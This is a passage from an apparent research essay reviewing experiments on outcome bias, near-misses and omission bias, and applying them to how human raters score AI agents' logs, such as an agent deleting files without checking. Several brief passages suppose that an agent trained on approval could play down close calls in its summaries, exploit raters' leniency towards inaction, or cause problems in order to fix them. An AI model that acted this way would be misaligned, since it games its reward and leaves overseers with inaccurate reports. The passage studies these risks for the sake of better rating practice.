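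Of the 30 players who could respond, 11 based their response only on the result, 14 on both the result and the choice of die, and none on the choice alone. The other five always gave the maximum reward. A selfish result cost the roller $4.29 on average compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost only $1.47.

Some of this effect was probably a wish to even out the money. In another version, the roller had no choice of die, and responders still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an even one. The remaining $2.12 or so depended on the roller having some control. That figure is the better guide to ratings of AI agents, because raters don't split money with the agent, and it is still larger than the $1.47 effect of the choice of die.

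Responders in this game filled in a worksheet with an answer for every combination of die and result before they learned what had happened. They could therefore compare the same choice with different results, as in joint evaluation, but luck still affected their answers. This fits the bath and flood cases, where results clearly affected punishment even when people saw both endings.

Other experiments let people see effort or strategy instead of intentions. In *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), one person judged another who worked on their behalf. Luck affected the judgments even though the judges could observe the worker's effort perfectly, which weakens the incentive to work hard. *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting and colleagues, 2021) describes three experiments in which an agent invested money for a client. The clients knew the exact investment strategy,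 yet the random result strongly affected both their evaluations of the agent and the rewards they paid. The effect persisted even when the clients had told the agent how much they wanted to invest.

What the judge is asked to decide may matter as much as the stakes. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, ran a smaller dice game with 117 students. Of 31 responders who could change the roller's earnings, 14 considered the choice of die and 14 considered the result, and some considered both. Another 31 could instead decide whether to play the next round with the same roller, and 24 of them considered the choice of die while eight considered the result. Martin and Cushman argue that punishment evolved to teach people to avoid harmful results, whereas choosing a partner requires predicting behavior, and intentions predict it better than accidents do.

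This suggests asking raters whether they would give an agent the same job again, rather than what score it deserves. But in an experiment by Baron and Hershey with 111 students, results affected answers to a similar question. The experiment asked participants whether they would let a fellow student choose between the ordinary deck and the mystery deck for them in future. When the student had picked the mystery deck first, then switched, and won both times, 13 participants became more willing and one became less willing. When the same choices led to two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Like Martin and Cushman's responders, these participants were deciding whom to rely on, but they saw only one result, while the responders considered every combination. A question about future use may therefore work only when raters can also see that the result could have been different.

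### Are people inferring hidden incompetence?

One objection to the bypass case is that participants may have reasonably inferred from the result that the physician overlooked a warning sign in this patient. Consistent with this, the effect was larger when participants judged physicians, who might have had private information, than when they judged patients.

Baron and Hershey tried to use stricter instructions to stop participants from inferring the physician's skill or knowledge from the result. They told 29 people that the physician neither performed the operation nor chose who did, knew nothing beyond what the participants knew, and could not have found out more. Among people who said that results shouldn't matter, decisions that turned out well still scored 2.9 points higher on the scale from −30 to 30. For the two surgery decisions also used in the earlier experiment with looser instructions,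 the difference fell from about 5 points to under 3. Such inferences may explain some of the original effect, but the samples are too small to be sure.

Participants also predicted that the lucky physicians would be 3.4 points more competent in the future, on a 100-point scale. Some who defended using results treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

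The experiments with wheels, dice and cards are better evidence against the objection. Spinning a fair roulette wheel takes no skill, and the participants knew the odds. Yet the average gap in ratings between winning and losing gambles was 9.9 points, about twice as large as for surgery on the same scale. In the dice game, the choice of die revealed everything relevant about the roller's decision. In the card experiment, participants reasoning sensibly would even have favored the student who lost with the mystery deck and then switched, yet they trusted that student less.

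The moral cases are harder to interpret because most of them leave the odds unstated. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the difference in perceived odds must be a bias, since it nearly disappears when people see both endings, but a rational rater would show the same pattern. If two farmers face the same river, a flood at one farm is evidence about the risk at both, so a rater who sees both farms should give them the same odds. A rater who sees only one farm and is unsure of the risk should put it higher after a flood. A rater who starts out thinking every probability equally likely would put the risk at 67% after an accident and 33% after none, a much wider gap than the 59% and 47% that people gave in the bath case.

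The version in which an expert states the odds is a fairer test of outcome bias, because it leaves participants little to infer from the outcome. The difference in blame was about half as large in that version as in the one without the expert. So when the odds are unknown, part of the effect of outcomes on moral judgments may be reasonable inference, and a smaller part is probably bias.

### What this predicts for a lucky agent

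These experiments predict that raters who see an agent delete files without checking and cause no harm will rate the decision higher than raters who see the same deletion destroy something important, even if everyone knows that such deletions go wrong one time in ten. In the bypass case, the gap was more than a fifth of the scale. It could be larger or smaller for agents, because the participants judged people, usually in cases a few sentences long, and had no rating guidelines. Hindsight about the odds should carry over well to agents, since it concerns the situation and not who is acting in it, but an urge to punish may carry over less.

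The experiments don't show that raters would prefer the lucky deletion to one the agent checked first. Participants in the roulette experiment preferred the safe option even to a winning gamble. But they could see the safe option, while a rater reading a trajectory with no check has to think of the check unprompted.

Joint evaluation worked in the experiments because participants saw the same decision with two results. Pairwise comparison of trajectories also shows raters two results, but they typically follow from two different series of actions, so raters can't tell how much of the difference is due to luck and how much to the agent's choices. A developer could instead rerun the agent's action many times in a test environment and show raters a good and a bad ending. Describing the other possible ending might be enough, since it worked about as well in the flood case. The developer could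 also use the reruns to find the true odds and state them alongside the trajectory.

A simpler approach is to hide the result, because a rater who never learns how the deletion ended can't be swayed by it. Having people estimate the odds first and then rate the decision with the result in view did little to reduce the result's effect on blame. The developer would have to keep the result from raters, because the judges in the experiment by Brownback and Kuhn did not avoid information about luck when they had the choice. Using independent third parties as judges did not help either, which is discouraging because hired raters are third parties. When the workers controlled the information, they used the judges' bias to reduce their own punishment. An AI agent that writes the summary its raters read would have a similar opportunity.

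Hiding results also has a drawback, because in a long trajectory the result may be the only sign of a mistake the rater overlooked. A developer could reduce this problem by asking raters to judge the decision before they see the result, and then asking separately whether the result exposed anything the agent could have found out beforehand.

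## Experiments on near-misses

People can interpret a near-miss as proof that a system held up or as a warning that it almost failed, and both interpretations fit the same facts. In experiments, people tend to favor the reassuring interpretation unless something draws their attention to the harm that nearly occurred.

### When harm "almost" happens

*Propensities and Counterfactuals* (Kahneman and Varey, 2012; first published in 1990) examines how people think about things that could have happened but didn't. It distinguishes two kinds of probability. A *disposition* is how likely an outcome was before the episode began, while a *propensity* is how likely it came to look as events unfolded. If a poor penalty taker hits the post, the disposition to score was weak, but the shot had a propensity to go in. People say that something "almost happened" when they can point to a moment at which it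 was about to happen, so their use of "almost" depends mainly on propensities.

This helps explain why some near-misses are hard to spot. Suppose an agent clears the full disk by deleting a batch of apparent leftovers without checking them, and all of them turn out to be worthless. The one-in-ten chance of disaster was a disposition. Nothing in the run came close to destroying an important file, so a rater can't point to a moment when disaster almost happened. Suppose instead that the batch included a folder of customer records, which the system refused to delete only because another program had it open. A rater who notices the error message will probably say that the agent almost destroyed the records. The agent made the same decision and was lucky in both runs, but only the run with the error message looks like a near-miss.

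### Rating a lucky manager

Even when people know about a near-miss, they may not hold it against the person who caused it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near-miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

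This pattern is hard to justify. If the outcome was evidence about the manager, the near-miss should have counted against the manager too. Suppose a quarter of dangerous situations end in harm, whoever caused them. A careless manager who gets into ten times as many dangerous situations as a careful one will have ten times as many failures and ten times as many near-misses, so a near-miss is as strong a sign of carelessness as a failure. Participants instead grouped the near-miss with the success, as if they were rating the damage.

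Similar ratings don't prove that people ignore near-misses completely, because an experiment can fail to detect a small penalty. But the participants included people who worked on space missions, so developers may not avoid the problem by hiring experts.

Dillon and Tinsley describe the failure to hold managers accountable for near-misses as a lost opportunity for both the manager and the organization to learn. Training an agent on ratings involves a similar loss. In the made-up proportion above, there are three near-misses for every disaster. If raters mark down only the disasters, the reward model gets a quarter of the possible warnings, and only after somebody has lost data. It also learns to score the agent's behavior in the near-misses as good.

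### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near-misses affect people's own choices. In a simulated mission, participants entered a rover's daily operations and could consult further information, including estimates of damage to its wheels. In one of these experiments, both groups saw data on failures, but only one also saw a paragraph about near-misses, according to the materials Dillon and Tinsley published with the paper. The student participants also had payoffs at stake.

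People with the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish this *felt risk* from *calculated risk*, the statistical probability of failure. The near-miss information lowered felt risk without necessarily lowering people's estimate of that probability. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that felt risk comes from association, so that memories of danger without harm make the next danger feel milder, whereas people work out calculated risk by following rules.

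Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people took each near-miss as evidence that the rover could withstand the strain, but people who reasoned this way would have to lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone whose estimate is unchanged, and who has as much to lose as before, has no new reason to take the risk.

Remedies that worked against outcome bias may not work for near-misses. An expert's statement of the odds helped in the flood case, where the result had changed people's estimates of the risk. But a near-miss can make people feel safer without changing their estimates. If a developer prints "deletions like this go wrong one time in ten" next to a trajectory, raters may believe the number and still feel comfortable with the deletion. For the same reason, asking raters to estimate the risk won't reliably show which of them feel safer because of a lucky run.

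### Resilient and vulnerable near-misses

Near-misses can reassure people about natural hazards as well. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* gives examples such as a change in the weather that saves a home from a wildfire and trees that happen to shield a house from a mudslide. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people with information about earlier near-misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In another experiment, about evacuating before a hurricane, near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

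Some descriptions of a near-miss do not reassure people. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls a near-miss *resilient* if people see the escape as a sign that they or their surroundings can withstand the hazard, and *vulnerable* if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Under Dillon's definitions, chance prevents the disaster in both cases, whereas AIHA credits good work for the resilient kind.

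The wording of a near-miss description can affect how people interpret the event. When people learn that an earlier storm passed without damage, they tend to see resilience and take fewer precautions against the next one. When the description also emphasizes the harm the storm could have done, they take more precautions than people who heard only that it did no damage. Experiments have found the same pattern with cruises during hurricane season and with deep-water oil drilling.

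Dillon thinks that a near-miss changes how bad people expect the consequences to be, not how likely they think the event is. After a harmless escape, people remember that the hazard did no damage, so it comes to seem mild. A reminder of the possible harm leads them to associate the hazard with damage instead. Optimism also seems to play a part. In a hurricane scenario, people who read about a harmless near-miss became more optimistic in general, but their general willingness to take risks did not change.

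According to AIHA, people who hear about a vulnerable near-miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near-miss. The reminder of harm cancels the false reassurance without adding caution. But if a near-miss shows that a setup is more dangerous than it seemed, people should take more precautions than they would have without the news.

These experiments may also test more than wording. A description that mentions actual damage, or explains how the harm would have come about, gives people information that the reassuring version leaves out, so someone who responds to it may be reasoning well. This hardly matters to a developer, because adding relevant facts to a log is as useful as rephrasing it. But calling an event a "near-miss" without explaining what could have happened may achieve less than the experiments suggest.

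Repeated near-misses can make the problem worse. AIHA gives the example of hospital infection control, where every nurse has seen breaches of the rules that led to no infection, and many conclude that the rules can be broken safely. That may be true of most germs, but believing it becomes deadly when a patient has Ebola. Similarly, a rater who has read hundreds of logs from test environments, where the files an AI agent deleted were dummies, may come to see unchecked deletion as a minor fault and then apply the same standard to an agent working on a company's real records.

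### When an agent rescues itself

Dillon's definition covers only escapes by chance, but the usual meaning in medicine is wider. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines a near-miss as an act or omission that could have harmed the patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. A nurse who catches a wrong dose just in time has had a near-miss under this definition but not under Dillon's.

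The wider definition suits a hospital that wants to find weak points, since a wrong dose reveals a problem no matter how the staff caught it. It suits raters less well, because they have to decide how much credit the agent deserves. An agent that destroys a folder and then restores it has made an error and corrected it. A rater who files the run under "near-misses" along with the lucky ones gives the agent no credit for its skill in recovering, while a rater who calls it a success ignores the error.

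*Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes research in a hospital's radiation oncology department, where staff could respond to the same close call by thinking "Oh, we almost made a huge mistake" or by feeling relieved that they had caught the error and delivered great care. Both interpretations can be true, since people may have worked carelessly up to the error and carefully afterwards.

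Raters can score the decision that created a danger separately from the recovery. The National Academies describe a model in which a near-miss begins with an initial failure, which may be human, technical or organizational, and continues with a dangerous situation. A rater could mark the step where the agent failed, the steps during which data was at risk, and the step that ended the danger.

Timing affects how much credit the agent deserves for the recovery. If the agent made a backup before it deleted anything, the backup was part of a sound decision, and the later restoration shows the precaution worked. If the agent deleted first and then found that somebody else had made a backup, it responded well but was lucky that the backup existed. A rater who looks only at the final state of the server would give both runs the same score.

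A rater should also not give a dramatic recovery more credit than an uneventful run. An agent trained on such ratings would have a reason to create problems and then solve them. The recovery itself can get a high rating, but the whole run should not score higher than one in which the agent checked the files and deleted only the leftovers.

### What helps people notice a near-miss

According to Tinsley, many man-made disasters, if not most, follow near-misses that organizations could have learned from but often didn't. Organizations sometimes fail to learn because of poor leadership, but also because of more basic features of human psychology. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which people pay more attention to near-misses.

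*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* analyzed a database of anomaly reports from NASA's unmanned missions. People reported more near-misses when the organization emphasized safety and when more was at stake in the project. Each condition had its own effect, and the two reinforced each other. Reporting rates are an imperfect measure, because people may recognize a near-miss and not report it, and important projects may attract more scrutiny. But in follow-up laboratory experiments, higher stakes and an emphasis on safety each made people more likely to distinguish near-misses from successes.

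Both conditions would be easy to reproduce in rating guidelines. A developer could begin the guidelines by explaining why safe procedure matters, and could tell raters what was on the server, for example that a folder with a meaningless name held a company's customer records. But these changes only affect what raters read, while a safety climate at NASA also includes years of seeing what happens to people who report problems. Raters may ignore a paragraph about safety if they lose pay for working slowly, or if a supervisor overrules their scores whenever an agent completed its task.

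People also differ in how they respond to near-misses. *Take a risk or proceed with caution* (2020) reports three studies of *prevention motivation*, a concern with avoiding losses and meeting obligations. People with a strong prevention motivation saw greater risks in a near-loss. A developer could choose such people as raters or write instructions that try to encourage this attitude. But raters focused on avoiding losses may also be too lenient toward an agent that does nothing, so the developer would have to check their ratings of inaction too.

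AIHA recommends explaining how often the behavior ends in an accident, as well as stressing how close the accident came. Given what Dillon and Tinsley found about felt risk, stating the frequency may not be enough on its own, but without it people may reasonably be reassured by the near-miss.

Raters can also overcorrect and give near-misses too much weight. AIHA points out that after a serious accident, investigators almost always find earlier near-misses that people ignored, but nobody catalogs the near-misses that no accident followed. A string of near-misses can also persuade safety professionals that an accident is "due", although bad luck doesn't build up. If guidelines make raters treat every error message as a narrow escape, raters will mark down sound runs. Developers can guard against this by checking whether the supposed warning sign is more common in runs that end badly.

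Evidence from real hazards is less consistent than the laboratory results. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions whether to leave. These people had taken an unneeded precaution, which differs from taking a risk and avoiding harm. They also had much more information than someone reading a paragraph in an experiment, including forecasts for the new storm. A long trajectory likewise contains many details besides the lucky escape, so a near-miss could affect raters less than it does in short written cases.

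### Making the escape visible in an agent's log

In all of these experiments, researchers told participants about the near-miss, or at least about the event they could interpret as one, but a rater often has to discover it. The table shows four ways an agent could clear the full disk without permanently losing any data.

| What happened | What prevented the loss | Sign in the log | Fair verdict |
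|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted without checking, and every file was worthless | Chance | Only the missing check | Poor decision |
| The agent tried to delete an important folder, but another program had it open | Chance | An error message | Poor decision |
| The agent deleted an important folder, then found somebody else's backup and restored it | Chance and skill | A search for a backup after the deletion | Poor decision, good recovery |
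| The agent made a backup, deleted an important folder by mistake and restored it | Care | A backup before the deletion | Mistake, but sound precautions |

The run in the first row is the hardest to recognize, because the only clue is a step that the agent didn't take. Raters would notice it more easily if the developer's software marked every irreversible command and showed whether a check or a backup came before it. The developer could also carry out the missing check after the run, on a saved copy of the server, and attach the result. A rater could easily overlook a note that the agent didn't look at the access dates, but learning that three of the 40 folders had been in use that morning would show the rater when harm almost happened. If all 40 folders had been idle for years, the result would be reassuring, but the rater should remember that the agent didn't know this when it chose.

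Raters also need an explanation when an error stops a harmful command. Logs contain many harmless errors, so a rater may mistake "folder in use" for a minor nuisance that the agent handled well. A note stating what the folder contained, and that the command would have erased it if run a few minutes later, would lead the rater to see a vulnerable near-miss instead of a resilient one. It would also show that the program using the folder, not the agent, prevented the loss.

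The agent's closing message is likely to have the opposite effect. "Disk cleared, one locked folder skipped" is accurate, but it makes the close call sound routine. An agent whose training rewards approval has no incentive to add that it would have erased customer records if the folder had not been locked. Raters should therefore get the description of a close call from the developer or an independent check, preferably before they read the agent's summary.

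Developers could test these measures by repeating Dillon and Tinsley's comparison with agent logs. Three groups of raters would read about the same unchecked deletion, but it would end in an ordinary success for one group, a near-miss for another and a loss of data for the third. A fourth group would read the near-miss with a note explaining what almost happened. If the note works, that group's ratings should move towards those for the loss of data. The experiment should also include a checked deletion that produced a harmless error message. If a note lowers the rating of that run too, it has only made raters more nervous.

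## Experiments on standing by and on limiting damage

An agent that does nothing leaves a short log with little to criticize, while an agent that sacrifices some data to save the rest leaves a visible loss. Psychologists have often studied how people judge harmful inaction, and their results suggest that raters will tend to be lenient towards a passive agent unless they expected it to act. There is much less research on damage-limiting actions.

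### Speaking up and keeping quiet

Spranca and colleagues told 57 students about John, a club tennis player who is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. Depending on the ending, John either recommends the dressing or says nothing when Lendl orders it himself. In every ending, he hopes Lendl will get a stomach ache. In another case, Ellen sees a car accident and wants to protect the guilty driver, who lives in her town. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing.

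The students saw all the endings side by side and used a 100-point scale to rate how immoral John and Ellen were. 65% rated every omission as less bad than the corresponding acts in the tennis case, and 68% did so in the accident case. Only one student rated an omission as worse. Among students who made a distinction, the average difference was 27.6 points, ranging from 1 to 70.

Students might have assumed that John wanted to harm Lendl more if he spoke. Spranca and colleagues therefore gave 36 people a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Thirty-three of them said John's intention was the same in both endings. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation more immoral, and none judged the silence more immoral. The bias was less common than in the original version, but averaging over more raters would not remove it because it ran in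 only one direction.

Omission bias and outcome bias also appeared together in the students' answers. Nine of the 57 judged John or Ellen more harshly when the plan worked than when it failed, and all nine also judged acts more harshly than omissions in the same case. Spranca and colleagues suggest that some people consider only what a person did and what happened, and ignore intentions and probabilities. Nine people are too few to be sure, but raters of this kind would overrate both a lucky agent and a passive one.

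Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans recruited online. Each participant read only one ending of each case, so nobody could compare an act with an omission. Participants still rated acts as more immoral than omissions, with Cohen's *d* of 0.45 in the tennis case and 0.47 in the accident case. When John's plan worked, for example, his average immorality score was 78 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64 if he had kept quiet. Jamison and colleagues estimated the original effects at 1.21 and 1.46, but they had to calculate these from counts of students who had seen every ending, so the smaller effects don't necessarily mean that the bias has shrunk.

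Separate evaluation also lets people infer intentions. Participants thought that John and Ellen had intended less harm when they stayed silent (*d* = 0.28 and 0.58), although the story gave them the same wish in every ending. Some of the leniency towards silence may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about motives, which equal intentions ruled out in the original study. Raters have less need to guess when a trajectory includes the agent's reasoning, because it may show that the agent considered a safe action and decided against it.

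Luck affected judgments of Ellen's silence more than judgments of her lie. When she lied, her average score was 80 if the police fined the innocent driver and 75 if they fined the guilty one. When she said nothing, the averages were 73 and 57. This pattern was only just statistically significant and did not appear in the tennis case, so it could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, raters will be most lenient towards an agent that leaves the full disk alone when no harm follows.

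### How large the effect is

The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines 49 effects from 21 samples and estimates the average omission bias at Hedges' *g* = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Hedges' *g* is nearly the same as Cohen's *d*. If ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 would mean that a random person judging an act was harsher than a random person judging an omission about 62% of the time. The figure would be 54% at the low end of the interval and 71% at the high end.

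The average is uncertain in other ways too. Some tests suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, although the effect survived most corrections for this. An earlier poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also covered 21 samples from 13 articles but gave an average of 0.80, so the choice of analysis evidently matters a great deal. According to the poster, about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and a few studies found almost no bias or the opposite one. We therefore can't infer the likely size of the bias in agent ratings from the average.

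The size of the omission bias varies somewhat with the type of offense. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, participants rated the wrongness of many offenses, each committed either by acting or by failing to act. The average rating for injuring someone was 20.0 for the act and 11.8 for the omission, a drop of 41%. For littering, it fell from 12.1 to 9.8, or 19%. Losing a company's files doesn't closely resemble either offense, but the littering result suggests that the bias isn't confined to matters of life and death.

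The published meta-analysis found stronger effects on judgments of morality and blame than on decisions. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior* fits this pattern. It reports no omission effect in people's own choices about giving, but describes earlier experiments in which other people punished selfish acts more than selfish omissions. Raters of AI agents judge somebody else's behavior, so the findings on morality and blame are more relevant to them.

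People also seem to anticipate this leniency toward inaction. In one of the earlier experiments, by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, players could get an unfair share of the money by letting a default take effect. The default was worse than another available split, yet players let it take effect more often when someone could punish them. An agent trained on the approval of similar judges would have the same incentive to let harm happen passively, and could learn to do so without understanding the judges.

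In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) tested whether the bias persists when punishing inaction is the more efficient way to prevent harm. Groups of five played repeated rounds of a game for real money. In one version, one player could press a red button to gain 40 units of the game's currency, at a cost of 120 to a victim. Two others could then press green buttons to restore the victim's money, at a total cost of 40 units. If nobody did, a bystander could propose fines, which took effect if the victim agreed. In another version, the harm required two red presses and only one player could undo it, so the group could prevent harm by making sure that this player always stepped in.

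Players still preferred to fine those who had caused the harm, although they partly considered which fines would be more efficient. Many also fined the players who had failed to repair it. Those who thought it equally fair to fine both groups were the most likely to do so. This gives a developer some reason to explain in the guidelines why inaction can be as harmful as a bad action, instead of just telling raters to treat the two alike. However, the link between players' views of fairness and their fines is only a correlation, and persuading raters that inaction can be as harmful may be harder than finding raters who already think so.

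### Why inaction looks better

Many people think an omission does less to cause harm than an action does. In the tennis experiment, 26 students showed omission bias and explained their views on causation clearly. Of these, 22 said that John played a larger part in Lendl's illness when he recommended the dressing than when he stayed silent, and that this justified rating the two cases differently. Spranca and colleagues argue that we should instead ask whether another available choice would have changed the outcome. A warning from John would have prevented the illness, so by that test his silence matters as much as his advice.

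In two further experiments, they tested which features of omissions lead people to excuse them. They told 27 participants, for instance, about a soldier who fails to let through a radio message that would send him on a dangerous mission. In one ending, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it there. In the other, he is standing in front of the antenna and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 participants thought the soldier standing in front of the antenna was worse, and none thought the reverse. When the antenna pointed the wrong way, the message would have failed to arrive even if the soldier hadn't been there.

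An agent's inaction should be compared with what a competent agent would have done, because the developer ran this agent instead of giving the job to a competent administrator. Comparing it with what would have happened without any agent would always excuse a passive one. If an agent does nothing about a full disk and the server fails, the server would also have failed if nobody had started the agent. A rater who reads only the log can't make the right comparison unless the developer describes what a competent agent would have done.

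People may also treat inaction as a neutral starting point. When Spranca and colleagues asked participants to rate medical decisions from −100 to 100, with 0 for neither good nor bad, participants gave a 0 to doing nothing 18 times and to treatment only seven times. People also tend to weigh losses more heavily than missed gains of the same size. A rater who uses the server's state before the agent acted as the starting point will see data lost through an action as a loss, but a benefit the agent failed to deliver as only a missed gain.

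Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, gave participants hypothetical decisions in which either an act or an omission could lead to the better outcome. Participants always judged an act that led to the worse outcome more harshly than an omission that did so. When the outcome was the better one, this gap shrank or reversed. Omission bias therefore gives little reason to expect raters to prefer a passive agent to one that deletes files without checking and succeeds. The bias is more likely to favor the passive agent when both agents' runs end badly.

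### When people expect action

In three experiments, Haidt and Baron varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim. For example, participants judged a lie and a deliberate silence when the two people were friends or strangers, and when one was the other's superior or they were equals. Participants still judged acts to be worse than omissions, but the gap was smaller when the person's role carried more responsibility for the victim. When judging people in those roles, participants seemed to think more about consequences than about forbidden acts.

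The difference narrowed but did not reverse, so giving an agent a responsible role may reduce raters' leniency towards inaction without removing it. The 2022 meta-analysis also found signs that responsibility matters, but only after an adjustment for the small number of studies. An AI agent that accepts a task takes on some responsibility, but its extent is often unclear. A rater who believes the agent was assigned only to delete leftovers may excuse it for ignoring a server about to fail, while a rater who sees it as the server's administrator probably won't.

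Recent events can affect judgments of regret in a way that a role alone doesn't. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) described two Dutch soccer coaches, Steenland and Straathof. Steenland fields three new players for the next match, and Straathof leaves his team unchanged. Both teams lose 3–0. Some participants also learned that both coaches had won their previous match 4–0, and others that both had lost it 4–0.

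| Previous match | Responsibility of the coach who changed his team (1–7) | Responsibility of the coach who changed nothing (1–7) | Share who thought the coach who acted would feel more regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 4.6 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Not mentioned | 4.0 | 4.0 | 78% |
| Lost | 3.2 | 5.2 | 31% |

Seventy-five students rated responsibility, and 390 people in three experiments answered questions about regret, meaning the emotion. After an earlier win, participants held the coach who interfered with a good team more responsible. After an earlier loss, they held the passive coach more responsible, and 69% thought he would feel more regret.

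In another experiment, both coaches ran amateur teams. When the teams had first lost to another amateur team, 42 out of 50 participants held the passive coach more responsible for the next defeat. When they had first lost to a top professional team, only 28 out of 50 did, which is close to an even split. Losing to a much stronger team is little evidence that a team needs to change. Participants sensibly took this into account, rather than expecting coaches to react to every defeat.

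Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss the related suggestion that some apparent omission bias is really a preference for whatever is normal. Doing nothing is usually normal, but not for a coach on a losing streak. Sunderrajan (2021), in *Are actions better than inactions*, reports that people prefer inaction when acting is costly or its outcome is uncertain. An agent that deletes files usually faces such uncertainty.

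These findings suggest that raters will judge a passive agent more severely if the log shows that a full disk crashed the server last month, but not that they will be better at recognizing good decisions. Participants gave Steenland credit for trying new players without knowing whether the new players were any better. Raters who see an alarming disk warning may likewise excuse an agent that deletes files without checking them, because it at least did something. Training on such ratings could teach an agent to respond to every failure with a hasty change.

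The coach experiments measured responsibility and regret, not the quality of the coaches' reasoning. Every participant was judging a person, and people may expect something different of a machine that stands by. The safest conclusion for developers is that context can reverse the direction of the error, so applying the same correction to all ratings of inaction would make some of them worse.

### Causing a small harm to prevent a larger one

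In the best-known research on this question, Ritov and Baron (1990) described a 10 in 10,000 chance that a child would die from flu and asked people for the highest risk from the vaccine that they would accept. Many would accept only a risk far below 10 in 10,000, which means they preferred a larger risk from the disease to a smaller risk that they would cause.

Later work by Asch and colleagues linked the bias to parents' real decisions about vaccination. According to Jamison and colleagues, critics objected that the questionnaires weren't designed for so fine a distinction. Connolly and Reb argued that vaccination involves complicated moral and social questions, that people may struggle to name an exact acceptable risk, and that a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be better. Their own results favored vaccination, according to a poster by Yeung and colleagues. Some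 experiments therefore show a reluctance to cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one, but this reluctance is hardly a fixed feature of human judgment.

Spranca and colleagues ran a simpler test with 48 participants. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that danger but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Participants rated both options from the point of view of a physician, a patient and a public health official. They also rated a version with the two probabilities swapped, which some participants saw first. The ratings below are averages across the three points of view, on a scale from −100 to 100.

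| Option | Risk of brain damage | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Treat, when doing nothing is riskier | 15% | 49 |
| Do nothing, when treatment is safer | 20% | −37 |
| Do nothing, when treatment is riskier | 15% | 62 |
| Treat, when doing nothing is safer | 20% | −57 |

Participants approved of the treatment with a 15% risk, which is a damage-limiting action. They rated it 86 points above doing nothing, but 13 points below an omission with the same risk. In 13% of the comparisons where treatment was safer, they rated the riskier omission higher. They made the opposite error in only 2% of the comparisons where doing nothing was safer. One participant admitted that the treatment was slightly less likely to cause harm but added that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

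These numbers are encouraging for an agent that has to limit damage. When people know both risks and see them side by side, most credit the agent for choosing the smaller one. But nobody in the experiment learned what happened to the patient. A rater of AI agents usually knows the result, and the experiments with surgery and roulette suggest that a bad one would lower the rating further. This is especially likely to affect an agent that limits damage, because even a perfectly executed intervention can still end in a loss.

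The problem is harder when the two harms fall on different people. Spranca and colleagues told participants about Sam, a mechanic who can switch a runaway train between two tracks, one with three men at the bottom and the other with two. Of the 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 ranked Sam lower for switching the train towards the three men than for leaving it headed towards them. When two men ended up in danger, ten participants ranked him higher if he had switched the train towards them to spare the other three, and nine ranked him higher if he had left it on its course towards the two. Four of those nine ranked switching the train towards the two men no higher than leaving it headed towards the three.

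Yeung and colleagues left dilemmas like Sam's out of their poster and considered only cases in which the same person or group faced both harms. Their averages therefore can't show how people would rate an agent that destroys one user's data to protect another's.

Raters' judgments also depend on how the options are presented. In experiments by Bartels (2008), people who evaluated a single decision to cause harm relied partly on moral rules. When people evaluated both choices at once, the total amount of harm influenced their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing harm did not. This seems to conflict with Yeung and colleagues, who found a larger omission bias when participants saw several versions. One possible explanation is that people who see options side by side focus on whatever differs between them. This would be the difference between acting and not acting when both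 cause equal harm, and the amount of harm when one option causes much more.

If that explanation is right, pairwise comparison could help a damage-limiting agent. A rater who sees only the interrupted deletion associates the agent with a loss of 20, but a rater who also sees a run in which another agent stood by and the faulty program destroyed everything can compare that loss with a loss of 100. This helps only if both runs began with the same emergency. Comparison with a routine cleanup that lost nothing will make the damage-limiting agent look worse.

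### Direct and indirect harm

Royzman and Baron (2002) found that people also care how directly an action causes harm. In one of their cases, a parasitic disease threatens a zoo that holds 200 species extinct everywhere else. The zookeeper can save the others by painlessly poisoning the five species in which the parasite reproduces. Alternatively, the keeper can poison the parasite, but the same poison will wipe out five equally valuable species. Both plans limit the loss to five species, but killing the animals is the means of stopping the disease in the first plan and a side effect in the second.

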